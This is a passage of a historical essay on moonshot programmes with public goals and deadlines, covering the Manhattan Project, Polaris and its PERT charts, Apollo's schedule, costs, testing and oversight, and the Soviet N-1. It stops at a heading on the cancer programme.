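# Public moonshot programmes with goals and deadlines: what made them succeed or fail, and what carries over to AI

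## Public goals with deadlines, and the wartime programmes behind the idea

A moonshot programme is a large technical effort with an ambitious stated goal and, usually, a public deadline. The name comes from President John F. Kennedy's promise in 1961 that the United States would land a man on the Moon and return him safely by the end of the decade. Governments and companies have since set similar goals with deadlines for cancer, energy, computing, genetics, vaccines and artificial intelligence. Policy scholars study public programmes of this kind as mission-oriented innovation policy, a term for research and industrial programmes that a government organises around a stated goal.

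*The Science of Moonshots*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that people at the organisation's own event on moonshots called the word tired, overused and overhyped, a marketing term for ambitious science in general. Haigh (2019), a historian of technology, makes a similar complaint in *Hey Google, What's a Moonshot?* about Google's research offshoot X, which calls itself a moonshot factory and prides itself on cancelling weak projects early. NASA could not do that, because it had accepted a fixed task and a fixed date. Haigh thinks such a deadline makes sense only when the basic science is already known, since nobody can schedule a fundamental discovery. The money then goes into developing known technologies further than any market would pay for.

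### The parts of a programme and the ways of judging it

A moonshot programme has a goal, a completion test, a deadline, money and an accountability mechanism. The goal is what its leaders promise to achieve, and the completion test is a check, agreed in advance, of whether they have achieved it. Some goals have an obvious test, such as whether a bomb explodes, but for a goal like "defeat cancer" someone has to write one. If the leaders leave the test vague, they can later change what the goal means or what counts as meeting it, which is called rescoping. Rescoping can be sensible when engineers learn that the first specification was poor, but it can also hide a failure. Outsiders have the most trouble telling which it is under self-grading, where the body that set the goal also defines it, measures it and declares it met.

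Managers work backwards from a public deadline to set milestones, which are intermediate results with their own dates. Prudent managers also keep schedule margin, which is spare time between the date engineers expect to finish and the date promised in public. To get money, a programme normally has to commit to an estimate. Accountability mechanisms, such as hearings, audits, review boards, published data and payment by result, then make the programme answer for its progress.

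When people call a programme a success or a failure, they may have any of four judgements in mind:

- whether it met its stated goal;
- whether it did so by the date;
- whether it kept to the cost estimate;
- whether the wider benefit followed, the one its backers used to justify it.

Programmes often meet some of these criteria and miss others. Whether a programme finished on time and within budget also depends on which date and which estimate one picks. A programme that raises its budget every year can finish "within budget". The wider benefit is the hardest to judge, because that requires knowing what would have happened without the programme, which nobody can observe.

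### Why the famous cases mislead

Apollo, the Manhattan Project and the Human Genome Project are the moonshots most people think of first, as the Federation of American Scientists notes. All three had a goal that anyone could state, but successful programmes alone cannot show whether clear goals help. Suppose a hundred programmes each set a clear goal and ten succeed. A historian who studies only those ten will find a clear goal every time and will not see that the other ninety failed. To find out whether clear goals help, one has to compare the success rates of programmes with and without them, which means counting the failures too.

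Failed moonshots are hard to find because people forget them. In 2004 President George W. Bush directed NASA to put astronauts back on the Moon by 2020. Haigh recounts that a review five years later found the effort so underfunded, over budget and behind schedule that it could not be saved. The programme had a deadline and a goal as clear as Kennedy's, but hardly anyone cites it. The Federation's example of a failure, Europe's Human Brain Project, also had a goal that can be stated in one sentence. The Federation concedes that there is little evidence of any kind about moonshots in general.

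Selection also distorts arguments about money, because a large but disappointing programme easily drops out of the comparison. American politicians kept citing the Manhattan Project and Apollo as proof of what concentrated research spending can do. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Congressional Research Service, 2009) puts their costs at about $22 billion and $98 billion in 2008 dollars. Federal energy research after the 1973 oil embargo had cost $118 billion, more than either, and most observers rated its results lower. This doesn't show that money is useless, since the energy spending stretched over 35 years and peaked at 0.1% of national income, against 0.4% for each of the other two.

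The Manhattan Project is a survivor in the same sense, because other countries also worked on nuclear fission during the war without building a bomb of their own. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the US Department of Energy's official history, describes their efforts. France fell to Germany in June 1940. Britain lacked the resources and sent its scientists to join the Americans. Japan could not keep the work at high priority as shortages grew. The Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 1949, and Germany was little closer to having one at the end of the war than at the start.

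### The Manhattan Project, 1942–1946

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project to build an atomic bomb, originally out of fear that Germany would build one first. Much of the physics was already known. Chemists in Berlin had split the uranium nucleus in late 1938, and in July 1941 a British committee codenamed MAUD argued that about ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make a bomb that existing aircraft could carry. But uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, and nobody had separated it in quantity.

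The project had one product, a bomb, but choosing it took time. In May 1941 a committee under the physicist Arthur Compton was still proposing three uses for uranium research: radioactive material to drop on an enemy, a power source for ships, and a bomb, which it did not expect before 1945. By December the government's scientific leaders had decided that only the bomb justified an all-out effort, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account published in 1945. The project also had only one customer, the government, which planned to use the bomb itself, so nobody had to consider what it would sell for.

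The planners could not settle how to make the explosive material. By May 1942 they had four candidate methods. Three separated uranium-235 from ordinary uranium. Gaseous diffusion forced a uranium gas through a porous barrier, the centrifuge spun it, and the electromagnetic method used magnets to bend a beam of charged atoms. The fourth used a nuclear reactor, then called a pile, to turn uranium into plutonium, a new element that also fissions. The committee in charge could find no front-runner and recommended pushing all four towards production at once. This is parallel development, which means paying for several routes to the same goal so that one failure does not stop the programme. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who took command in September 1942, followed the rule that time was worth more than money and that even wrong decisions were better than none.

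In November he and his colleagues dropped the centrifuge, whose test models kept shaking apart, and sent the other methods straight to full-scale plants without the usual pilot stage. All of them then ran into trouble. The magnet coils in the first electromagnetic unit at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, shorted out, and Groves had to shut the unit down. The first four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late. The gaseous diffusion plant was under construction before anyone had made a working barrier. In 1944 Groves took up a fifth method, thermal diffusion, which the Navy had been pursuing on its own and his scientific advisers had passed over in 1942 as too slow.

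The routes began as competing alternatives, but Groves ended up joining the uranium ones in series, with one plant's slightly enriched output feeding the next. Parallel development therefore did more than guard against one method failing, because it let several partly successful methods combine into one that worked. The plutonium route stayed separate and supplied a second type of bomb.

*The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) breaks down the project's spending to the end of 1945. About 80% paid for the plants that made explosive material, and 4% went to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs and that dominates popular accounts. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, concludes that the project was more an industrial undertaking than a scientific one, and that Germany failed to build a bomb mainly because it never reached the industrial stage.

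#### Dates and estimates

Groves set very tight internal deadlines, but nobody publicly promised a date. The closest equivalent was the forecasts that Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research, sent to President Franklin Roosevelt. In March 1942 Bush thought a bomb was possible in 1944. In December he moved this to the first half of 1945 and warned that anything earlier was unlikely. The chemical company DuPont, which Groves was courting to build the plutonium plant, thought mass production by 1945 was the best case and unlikely. The first test came in July 1945, about two weeks later than Bush's second forecast and more than half a year later than his first.

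The cost forecasts were far less accurate. Groves recalled in his memoir, excerpted in Isegoria's *It was much less than our total over-all spending*, that when he got the job he heard the project would cost less than $100 million. At the end of that year, Bush sent Roosevelt a report that put the cost at $400 million, according to Wellerstein (2011), *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget*, or at half a billion, according to Gosling. Sources also differ on the final total, mostly because they stop counting at different dates. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* covers 1942 to 1945, while Groves's figures, quoted in Pry (2010), *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States*, run to the end of 1946.

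| Date | Amount | What it covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1941 | $50–100 million (estimate) | Separating enough uranium-235 | Gosling |
| Original project estimate | $148 million | 1942 to 1944 | Congressional Research Service |
| December 1942 | $400–500 million (estimate) | The full programme Roosevelt approved | Wellerstein; Gosling |
| End of 1945 | $1.89 billion (spent) | Plants and operations from 1942 | Brookings |
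| End of 1946 | $2.19 billion (spent) | The whole project | Pry |

The final cost of about $2.2 billion was some fifteen times the $148 million estimate and four or five times what Roosevelt approved. The approved figure is the fairer test of the managers, because by then they had chosen their methods and had a rough idea of the scale. The $148 million figure is a better guide to what any leader should expect from an estimate made before anyone has built anything.

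#### Who was watching

An overrun of that size would normally have got the project into trouble with Congress. Bush had anticipated this and told Roosevelt that defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". He also doubted that a committee would believe the bomb could work. The War Department therefore hid the money inside other Army budget lines.

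Accounts differ on how much Congress knew. The Congressional Research Service says congressional leaders approved what amounted to a blank cheque in February 1944 while "completely in the dark". Pry disputes this, naming seven leaders of the House and Senate whom the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, and others had briefed. According to Groves, the House leaders heard about the science, the schedule and the power of the weapon, then told members of the appropriations committees not to question certain items. Pry fairly calls the leaders' help indispensable, but it was limited to money and secrecy. Only seven of 531 members knew, and nothing suggests that they checked on costs or progress.

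In February 1945 Under Secretary Patterson, who handled much of the Manhattan Project's funding, reported that it had spent $1.2 billion, employed 120,000 people and was surrounded by rumours of waste (Patterson, 1945, *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*). Senator Harry Truman's committee on war spending had already tried to visit the plutonium site and been refused. Now a congressman named Engel was threatening to demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson told Engel that the country's best scientists and companies were behind the work, and that he himself did not know its nature. He advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy him "for the time being".

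Gosling calls the secrecy a blessing in disguise, since Groves could put hundreds of millions of dollars into unproven processes without worrying about peacetime politics. The secrecy probably did speed up the project. There was some internal review: senior officials met on policy, and in November 1942 a committee of engineers toured the laboratories and re-ranked the methods. But this review missed things. Compton built the first experimental reactor under a sports stadium in Chicago without telling Groves or the scientific committee that oversaw the work, and they had to satisfy themselves afterwards that it would not run out of control in the middle of the city. The secrecy worked against Germany and Japan, but Soviet spies got in.

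The original reason for building the bomb, the fear that Germany would get one first, had disappeared before the bomb was ready. Allied investigators found in 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a weapon. By April 1945, *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945) gave the purpose as winning the war more quickly and saving American lives. Germany surrendered that May, and Japan surrendered days after the second bomb fell. Historians still disagree about how much the bombs contributed to Japan's surrender, because the Soviet Union declared war on Japan in the same week.

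So the programme that later leaders have held up as a model, most recently for AI, had a clear product and almost unlimited wartime priority. But it had no public goal or deadline, so voters could not have held anyone to one.

### Polaris and its planning charts

The US Navy's Polaris programme of the late 1950s was closer to the later pattern. Its goal was a ballistic missile with a range of over a thousand miles that a submarine could fire from under water, which many at the time thought was out of reach. The Navy had planned to have a first version at sea in 1963. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, the Defense Department brought the date forward to 1960. The Navy met the new deadline. The submarine *George Washington* fired a Polaris missile from under water in July 1960 and left on patrol in November. To meet the deadline, the Navy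 rescoped the programme early and openly, accepting a shorter range for the first missiles than it had originally wanted and leaving the full range to a later version. This gave the engineers a problem they could solve in the time.

For years managers gave much of the credit for Polaris to a planning method called the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, or PERT. The Navy's Special Projects Office, which ran Polaris, developed PERT with civilian contractors in 1958. *From Technical Solution to Managerial Transformation* (Chao, 2026) describes it as a response to immature technology and intense schedule pressure.

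PERT starts with a network of every task and the tasks that must come before it. For each task, engineers give an optimistic duration *a*, a most likely duration *m* and a pessimistic duration *b*. The method estimates the expected duration as (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, as (*b* − *a*)/6. A task that might take 4, 6 or 14 weeks has an expected duration of 7 weeks and a standard deviation of about 1.7 weeks. A computer adds up the expected durations along every chain of tasks, and the longest chain, called the critical path, gives the expected finish. Squaring the standard deviations along that path, adding them and taking the square root gives the standard deviation for the whole project. If the expected finish is week 100 with a standard deviation of 8 weeks, the calculated chance of meeting a week 108 deadline is about 84%.

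The arithmetic is sound enough, but it overstates the chance of finishing on time when several chains of tasks are almost as long as the critical one, since any of them can cause a delay. The larger weakness is that the answer depends entirely on the engineers' three guesses, and it helps only if somebody uses it.

The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky found that this last condition often failed. In *The Polaris System Development* (1972), he concluded that PERT was as much a device for protecting the programme from outside interference as an effective management tool. In a passage quoted by Laufer (2014), he wrote that computers, coloured charts and fluent publicity men gave the office a reputation for superb management, and "It mattered not whether the parts of the system functioned or even existed." People believed in the system for long enough that the office won its fights for money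 and priority, and the comptrollers and auditors left it alone. Laufer also cites later work by Davies and Hobday, who say that PERT was not used to build the missile.

This is one case study, and it states its finding in two ways. The claim that the tool served partly to protect the programme is milder than the claim that the tool's parts need not have existed. The study has still held up well. Forty years later, Engwall (2012), in *PERT, Polaris, and the realities of project execution*, returned to Sapolsky's book to credit its contribution and to examine what such techniques do in real projects.

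This finding is a reason to be careful about judging a moonshot by its paperwork. PERT looked like an accountability mechanism because it gave dates and probabilities for every part of the job. But the Polaris office kept overseers away by showing them a great deal, much as Groves had done by telling them nothing, so neither programme's success is evidence that outside scrutiny or PERT helps. PERT still spread widely, and Haigh lists it among the Cold War management tools that NASA's planners built on when they had to work back from Kennedy's deadline.

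## 1961–1972: the Apollo programme

On 25 May 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. Groves had never had to give Congress a goal and a deadline. NASA, the civilian space agency responsible for the landing, was two and a half years old, and American astronauts had spent a total of fifteen minutes in space. NASA landed two men on the Moon on 20 July 1969, five months before the deadline.

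### How the date was set

In mid-1959, almost two years before Kennedy's speech, NASA's planners chose a crewed lunar landing as the natural successor to Project Mercury, which aimed to put the first American in orbit (Logsdon, 1970, *Planning for a Lunar Journey*). The Air Force had offered in 1958 to land a man on the Moon by the end of 1965 for $1.5 billion. Logsdon thinks the Air Force's estimates were so optimistic because it was trying to sell a programme, and that NASA's slower committees made more accurate ones.

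In February 1961 a NASA group under George Low, who ran its crewed flight programme, reported that a Moon landing needed no new inventions. It thought a landing could happen in 1968 or 1969 if two spacecraft could meet and join in orbit, a manoeuvre called rendezvous, or in 1970 or 1971 with a single giant rocket. It put the cost at $7 billion. In March NASA asked Kennedy for an extra $200 million, partly to bring the first landing forward from 1973 to 1970. He granted about $126 million.

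On 12 April the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth. Two days later Robert Seamans, NASA's third-ranking official, testified to a House committee. Representative David King believed that the Soviet Union meant to land on the Moon in 1967, the fiftieth anniversary of the Russian Revolution, and asked whether NASA could match that date. Seamans replied that NASA's target was 1969 or 1970 but, when pressed, said that 1967 might be achievable with far more money. Seamans (2005), in *Project Apollo*, recalls leaving the hearing worried that he had got ahead of the president, and one of Kennedy's advisers complained to the NASA administrator, James Webb.

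The draft of Kennedy's speech then included the 1967 date. Webb saw the draft a few days before the speech, telephoned the speechwriter, Ted Sorensen, and asked for a looser commitment. They settled on "within the decade", and Kennedy told Congress that the landing should come "before this decade is out". *The NASA Position* attributes the request to NASA's experience of missing target dates, and says Webb wanted two more years to deal with whatever went wrong.

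NASA kept 1967 as its internal working target. In June 1961 a study under William Fleming, an assistant to Seamans, broke the job into 1,200 tasks and estimated the time, staff and cost of each, an approach similar to PERT. Fleming's team thought the 1967 target was feasible for about $12 billion, provided that the money came at once, there was no catastrophe and labour disputes did not slow the work. The time between the 1967 target and the deadline at the end of 1969 was Apollo's schedule margin, and NASA used nearly all of it.

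Kennedy's public date was close to the one NASA had given Congress six weeks earlier, and the landing fell inside Seamans's range. The promise was therefore less ambitious than it sounded, but it was still risky. Robert Gilruth, who led the team building the spacecraft, told Kennedy before the speech that he was not sure they could reach the Moon at all, as he recalled in NASA's *Managing the Moon Program* (1999). The early forecasts got the date right only because Congress went on to spend more than three times what Low's group had assumed.

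*NASA's Joint Confidence Level Paradox* (Butts, 2009), a critique of the agency's record on estimates, puts Apollo's schedule overrun at 40%, measured against a 1967 target date. Apollo did meet Kennedy's deadline.

### What it cost

Webb padded the cost as well as the date. According to Butts, NASA's managers raised the estimators' $7 billion to between $10 billion and $12 billion, and within hours of receiving that figure, Webb changed it to $20 billion and sent it to Vice President Lyndon Johnson. Seamans later wrote, "We were aghast!" *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities* also reports that Webb gave Kennedy an estimate of more than $20 billion two days after Gagarin's flight, and that Kennedy put off a decision because of it.

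NASA told Congress in 1973 that Apollo had cost $25.4 billion, 27% more than Webb's figure and over three and a half times what the estimators had first proposed. The most accurate estimate came in December 1960, when President Eisenhower's science adviser told the cabinet that a landing would cost between $26 billion and $38 billion. Eisenhower did not want to pay for one. Seamans, who was in the room, remembers sighs, and then laughter when somebody said the scientists would want to go to the planets next.

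NASA had to work constantly to secure its funding each year. Kennedy was interested in Apollo mainly as a contest with the Soviet Union that his country could win. In a meeting he recorded in November 1962, he told Webb, "I'm not that interested in space". He had proposed a joint Moon mission to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ten days after his speech, and he did so again in 1963. To maintain funding, Webb gave as many people as possible a stake in the programme. *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* reports that NASA spent 80 to 90% of its budget on contracts. The number of contractor employees working for NASA rose from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965. Webb also used the deadline to defend the budget, warning congressional committees that even a small cut would make a landing impossible within the decade. After Kennedy was assassinated in November 1963, Webb sometimes presented Apollo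 as a memorial to him.

The following figures for NASA's total spending come from the federal government's historical budget tables. About three-fifths of that spending went to Apollo and the projects that supported it.

| Fiscal year | NASA outlays ($ billion) | Share of all federal outlays |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 0.7 | 0.8% |
| 1962 | 1.3 | 1.2% |
| 1963 | 2.6 | 2.3% |
| 1964 | 4.2 | 3.5% |
| 1965 | 5.1 | 4.3% |
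| 1966 | 5.9 | 4.4% |
| 1967 | 5.4 | 3.4% |
| 1968 | 4.7 | 2.7% |
| 1969 | 4.3 | 2.3% |
| 1970 | 3.8 | 1.9% |
| 1971 | 3.4 | 1.6% |
| 1972 | 3.4 | 1.5% |

Some accounts give a higher peak. *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* puts it at 5.3% in 1965, probably because it divides NASA's budget by an older measure of federal spending that left out trust funds such as Social Security.

Apollo's funding peaked three years before the landing. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* argues that this early money was a large part of why Apollo met its deadline, because engineers could work on the hard problems while there was still time to solve them. Most later NASA programmes ran late, and few of them had money so early.

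Published totals for Apollo range from $19.4 billion to $28 billion. In *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, Dreier (2019) used NASA's old budget submissions to explain the differences. Rockets, spacecraft and operations cost $20.6 billion, and the often-repeated $19.4 billion is a faulty count of those same items. Adding launch sites, laboratories, salaries and tracking stations brings the total to $25.8 billion, close to the figure NASA gave Congress. Adding the robotic Moon probes and Project Gemini, which rehearsed techniques for Apollo, brings it to $28 billion.

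Adjusting for inflation widens the gap between estimates of Apollo's cost. Dreier's $25.8 billion becomes $309 billion in 2025 dollars using NASA's price index for aerospace work. The Congressional Budget Office, whose figure Butts quotes, estimated $170 billion in 2005 dollars, and the Congressional Research Service's total is lower still. A claim that a new project is "bigger than Apollo" is therefore hard to assess unless it gives the total and the index used.

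### Choosing a route

NASA considered three ways to get astronauts to the Moon's surface and back. In direct ascent, one enormous rocket called Nova would launch a spacecraft that would land on the Moon and fly home in one piece. In Earth-orbit rendezvous, several smaller rockets would launch the parts or the fuel, and astronauts would combine them in Earth orbit. In lunar-orbit rendezvous, the main ship would orbit the Moon while a small lander went down and came back up to meet it. Only the lander would need fuel for landing and taking off, and the fuel and heat shield for the trip home would stay in lunar orbit.

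A committee under Bruce Lundin compared the options in June 1961. It thought lunar-orbit rendezvous might halve the weight that had to leave Earth orbit, so one rocket of a size then under design could do the work of two or three. But it rejected the idea because a crew that missed its ship near the Moon would die there, whereas a crew could come home if a rendezvous failed near the Earth. John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley laboratory, kept arguing for it in letters and reports, and Seamans had it reviewed again. NASA adopted lunar-orbit rendezvous in mid-1962, over the objections of Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner.

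That year of argument held up other work. North American Aviation was building the command module, where the crew would live, and the service module, which held the spacecraft's main engine. According to *Matching Modules and Missions*, the firm's Apollo manager wrote to NASA on 1 June 1962 to complain that deliveries were slipping further behind and that he could not build the service module without knowing what it was for. But the decision let NASA make each landing with one launch of one rocket, the Saturn V, and drop Nova.

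It also required a new machine, the lunar module, which nobody had started on. NASA put this lander under contract a year after the command module. NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight* identifies it as the part that ultimately determined the schedule, since no lander fit to touch down on the Moon existed until the summer of 1969. Its designers had technical problems that extra money would not have solved any faster.

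In 1962 Brainerd Holmes, who ran the crewed programme, wanted another $400 million because he privately feared that its schedule would slip without it. Webb refused to ask Congress for the money, and refused again when Holmes proposed to take it from NASA's science budget. Holmes complained to the press and to Kennedy. Kennedy let Webb's decision stand, and Holmes resigned in June 1963.

### All-up testing

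George Mueller, an engineer from the missile industry, replaced Holmes and found that Holmes had been right about the schedule. At its September 1963 pace, Apollo might not land anyone until 1971. Mueller tried to save time by cutting test flights rather than by seeking more money.

Wernher von Braun's rocket team in Alabama tested new rockets one stage at a time. The first flights used a working first stage with dead weight on top, and later flights added working upper stages. The Saturn I carried a load of sand on its first flight, in October 1961. This method meant that early flights tested only the bottom of the rocket and a crew had to wait for many launches. In a memo of 31 October 1963, *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule*, Mueller told NASA's centres to fly every stage live, with a complete spacecraft, from the first Saturn V onwards. He called such flights "all-up", and the method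 became known as all-up testing.

The memo's official schedule had six Saturn Vs flying without a crew before astronauts boarded the seventh in April 1968. But Mueller also told planners to assume that two successful flights would be enough, so astronauts could board the third, due in July 1967.

| Saturn V | Mueller's official plan, October 1963 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First | January 1967, no crew | November 1967, no crew (Apollo 4) |
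| Second | April 1967, no crew | April 1968, no crew (Apollo 6) |
| Third | July 1967, no crew | December 1968, crew to lunar orbit (Apollo 8) |
| Fourth | October 1967, no crew | March 1969, crew in Earth orbit (Apollo 9) |
| Fifth | December 1967, no crew | May 1969, crew to lunar orbit (Apollo 10) |
| Sixth | February 1968, no crew | July 1969, first landing (Apollo 11) |
| Seventh | April 1968, first crew | November 1969, second landing (Apollo 12) |

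On paper, putting a crew on the third Saturn V instead of the seventh saved four launches and nine months. The saving was about the same at the actual launch rate. Between December 1968 and July 1969 NASA launched a Saturn V roughly every ten weeks, so four more test flights at that rate would have delayed the first landing from July 1969 to about April 1970. Even if NASA had fitted two of the four into the long gap in 1968, the landing would have come in December 1969, only weeks before the deadline.

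NASA would therefore probably have missed Kennedy's date without Mueller's plan. The table also shows that even a cautious schedule gave little protection against delays. Mueller had chosen dates that he thought NASA could meet or beat, and had asked contractors to deliver the rockets months before those dates, yet the first Saturn V flew ten months late and the first crew eight months late.

### Who checked on NASA

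Apollo had far more outside scrutiny than the Manhattan Project or Polaris. NASA launched its rockets in front of reporters, so its failures were public. In one, a Mercury capsule ran through its whole flight sequence, including releasing its parachute, while the booster stayed on the pad. NASA still judged the success of individual missions itself. Seamans, its general manager, recalls that a mission counted as a success only if it achieved all its stated objectives, and that he decided whether it had. The success rate rose from about 55% in the early 1960s to 80% by the middle of the decade. The programme as a whole didn't need a judge, because it would be clear whether a man had walked on the Moon and come home.

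Congress held annual hearings on NASA's budget, and these had some effect. In 1963 the House science committee cut $474 million from NASA's $5.7 billion request and limited how much the agency could move between programmes, according to Time's *Still Moonward Bound*. Individual members also followed particular projects. Benson and Faherty (1978), in *Moonport*, describe Representative Emilio Daddario repeatedly returning to the launch complex in Florida, whose cost had risen from about $400 million to nearly $500 million in a year.

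The hearings did not cover the state of the hardware. In late 1965 General Samuel Phillips, the Air Force officer who directed Apollo under Mueller, took a team into North American Aviation to find out why the spacecraft and the Saturn V's second stage were late and over budget. He sent the company's president a summary with a strongly worded letter demanding changes. His review was probably the toughest check on Apollo before 1967, but NASA kept it between itself and the company, and members of Congress learned of it only after three astronauts had died.

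### The fire

On 27 January 1967 Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown in the first Apollo spacecraft meant to carry a crew. Fire broke out in the cabin, which technicians had filled with pure oxygen at slightly more than atmospheric pressure, and all three died. The hatch opened inwards, and Seamans told reporters that the rising pressure had held it shut with a force of about four tons.

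President Johnson let NASA investigate itself rather than appoint a presidential commission, which might have taken more than a year. The accident board worked in private and reported in a little over two months. It could not identify the spark for certain, though it suspected faulty wiring, and it criticised NASA and North American for the flammable material in the cabin, poor workmanship, and failing to prepare for a fire during a ground test. The report was severe for an agency judging itself. Webb was less open with Congress. Seamans thought Webb took secrecy to an extreme at the hearings, but came round to his view years later when he ran an agency himself.

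The best evidence that the deadline contributed to the fire is the condition of the spacecraft. North American shipped it to Florida with 113 significant engineering changes still to make, then issued more than 600 others. A programme with time to spare would have finished the work at the factory. Phillips had also warned the company about its performance a year earlier, and NASA had decided that the company was improving enough to carry on.

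But the two design choices that killed the crew, the pure-oxygen cabin and the hatch that could not be opened quickly, were made before the rush. Mercury and Gemini had flown with pure oxygen and had no fires, so engineers had stopped worrying about it. According to *Matching Modules and Missions*, NASA told North American in 1962 not to fit a hatch that opened with explosives, because an accidental release in space would kill anyone not wearing a pressure suit. The explosive hatch on Grissom's own Mercury capsule had blown open after splashdown in 1961, and he had nearly drowned. Schedule pressure is a good explanation for the unfinished work and for why nobody reconsidered the oxygen, but a slower programme might well have made the same two choices.

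A Senate committee concluded that the faults Phillips had found did not cause the fire, but that NASA should have told the committee about them.

Astronauts did not fly again until Apollo 7, on 11 October 1968, more than twenty months after the fire. In that time engineers fitted a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, replaced much of the flammable material and changed the mix of gases used in the cabin on the launch pad. NASA's history of the programme puts the delay at more than a year. That would have broken a promise to land in 1967, but Webb's two extra years were enough to cover it. The Saturn V and the lunar module were also running late, which reduced the effect of the fire on the schedule.

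### Apollo 8, and whether Apollo skipped steps

NASA worked up to Apollo partly in steps. Mercury showed that astronauts could work in orbit. Gemini's ten crewed flights in 1965 and 1966 covered spacewalks, rendezvous, docking and two-week missions, all of which Apollo needed. Bill Tindall, who planned the Gemini missions, told the 1989 workshop that NASA had "some pretty nice stepping stones" and had not jumped straight into Apollo.

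Max Faget, NASA's head of spacecraft engineering, gave the same workshop a different account. Before Kennedy's speech, he said, engineers had imagined separate programmes to fly around the Moon, then orbit it, and eventually use that experience to land. The deadline compressed them into one. Mueller compressed the programme further in 1963 by cancelling every crewed flight on the Saturn I.

The boldest cut came in August 1968. The lunar module was late, so Apollo 8 could not test it in Earth orbit in December as planned. Low, who by then managed the spacecraft programme in Houston, proposed sending the command and service modules to orbit the Moon without it. The idea was more appealing because American intelligence thought the Soviet Union might soon fly cosmonauts around the Moon. In September an uncrewed Soviet craft made the trip with tortoises on board. Webb, who was abroad when the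 proposal reached him, disliked it, but NASA's leaders agreed to it on condition that Apollo 7 went well. They announced the mission in November.

Apollo 8 would be the first crewed flight of the Saturn V, since Apollo 7 had flown on a smaller rocket. On the second Saturn V flight, in April 1968, the rocket shook violently along its length, two of the five second-stage engines shut down early, and the third stage failed to restart. Mueller's own rule required two successful flights before a crew could fly, so the third rocket did not qualify. Engineers found the causes and tested the repairs on the ground, and NASA launched the third rocket with three men aboard. They had no lander, and so no backup engine to bring them home. The crew of Apollo 13 survived an explosion on the way to the Moon in April 1970 only because they could use their lander as a lifeboat, and the same explosion would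 have killed the crew of Apollo 8.

NASA skipped flights and took at least one risk that its own rules advised against, but it did not skip testing. Every stage of the Saturn V ran on a test stand before it flew. After Apollo 8, one crew tried out the lander in Earth orbit and another flew one to within about fifteen kilometres of the Moon's surface before NASA attempted a landing. NASA tested all the main parts of the journey at least once before relying on them, but in far fewer launches than anyone had planned in 1961.

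### The Soviet attempt

The Soviet Union was ahead in 1961 but was not yet racing to the Moon, although Congressman King and other Americans assumed it was. In late 1962 its leaders had still not committed to a landing, and they doubted that the Americans were serious. They approved a landing in August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy, with a secret target of 1967 or 1968.

By then the Soviet lunar work was split. Sergei Korolev, who had built the rocket that launched Gagarin, was responsible for the landing, while his rival Vladimir Chelomei had a separate project to fly around the Moon. Korolev fell out with the country's leading engine builder over which fuels to use, so his Moon rocket, the N-1, had to rely on smaller engines from another factory. Its first stage had thirty engines, compared with five on the Saturn V. Korolev died in January 1966.

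The N-1 was also an all-up rocket, with every stage live from the first flight. But the programme never built a stand for firing the complete first stage, so its engineers could learn how the thirty engines behaved together only by launching them. All four flights, between February 1969 and November 1972, failed before the first stage had finished its burn. The second, seventeen days before the American landing, destroyed the launch pad. The Soviet government cancelled the rocket in the 1970s and denied for years that there had been a race. In November 1989, American engineers visiting a Moscow institute photographed the Soviet lunar lander.

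The Soviet programme is a useful comparison because it had the same goal, a deadline and brilliant engineers, and failed. It also started later, spent less and divided the work among rivals, and comparing two programmes cannot show which of these differences mattered most. The N-1 is evidence against concluding from Apollo that testing everything at once is simply a faster way to build. Mueller could risk six stages on two flights because NASA had already spent years and a great deal of money firing each stage on the ground.

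### After the landing

Apollo was less popular at the time than it is in retrospect. When Gallup asked Americans in May 1961 whether they wanted to spend an estimated $40 billion on sending a man to the Moon, 58% said no and 33% said yes. In most polls through the decade, between 45 and 60% thought the government was spending too much on space. Even in July 1969, only 53% said the landing had been worth the cost. Apollo depended on two presidents and a Congress that Webb knew how to handle, and it did not need public enthusiasm as long as they supported it.

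Support for Apollo began to weaken well before the landing. NASA's spending fell every year from 1966 to 1971. The agency estimated that it needed $450 million in 1967 to use Apollo hardware for longer stays on the Moon and for a space station, but it got $80 million. It had planned ten landing missions, Apollo 11 to Apollo 20, but cancelled three in 1970. Of the seven that flew, six landed, the last in December 1972, and nobody has walked on the Moon since. Two of the fifteen Saturn Vs NASA ordered never flew and became museum exhibits.

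Webb had seen the danger in 1962. In the recorded meeting, Kennedy wanted him to agree that the landing was NASA's top priority, but Webb held out for the broader aim of American preeminence in space, with the Moon as its centrepiece. Kennedy publicly accepted much of this, but Congress had paid for a landing, a goal that was easy to verify and just as easy to declare finished. NASA's budget proposal in 1973 gave the reason for ending the funding as "the planned objectives of the Apollo program have been accomplished."

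## From 1971: the Apollo model applied to cancer and energy

The Moon landing made people ask what else the United States could do with enough money and a deadline. Within five years, American politicians had used Apollo's language to promise that the country would conquer cancer by 1976 and end its dependence on foreign energy by 1980, but it did neither.

### A cure for the bicentennial

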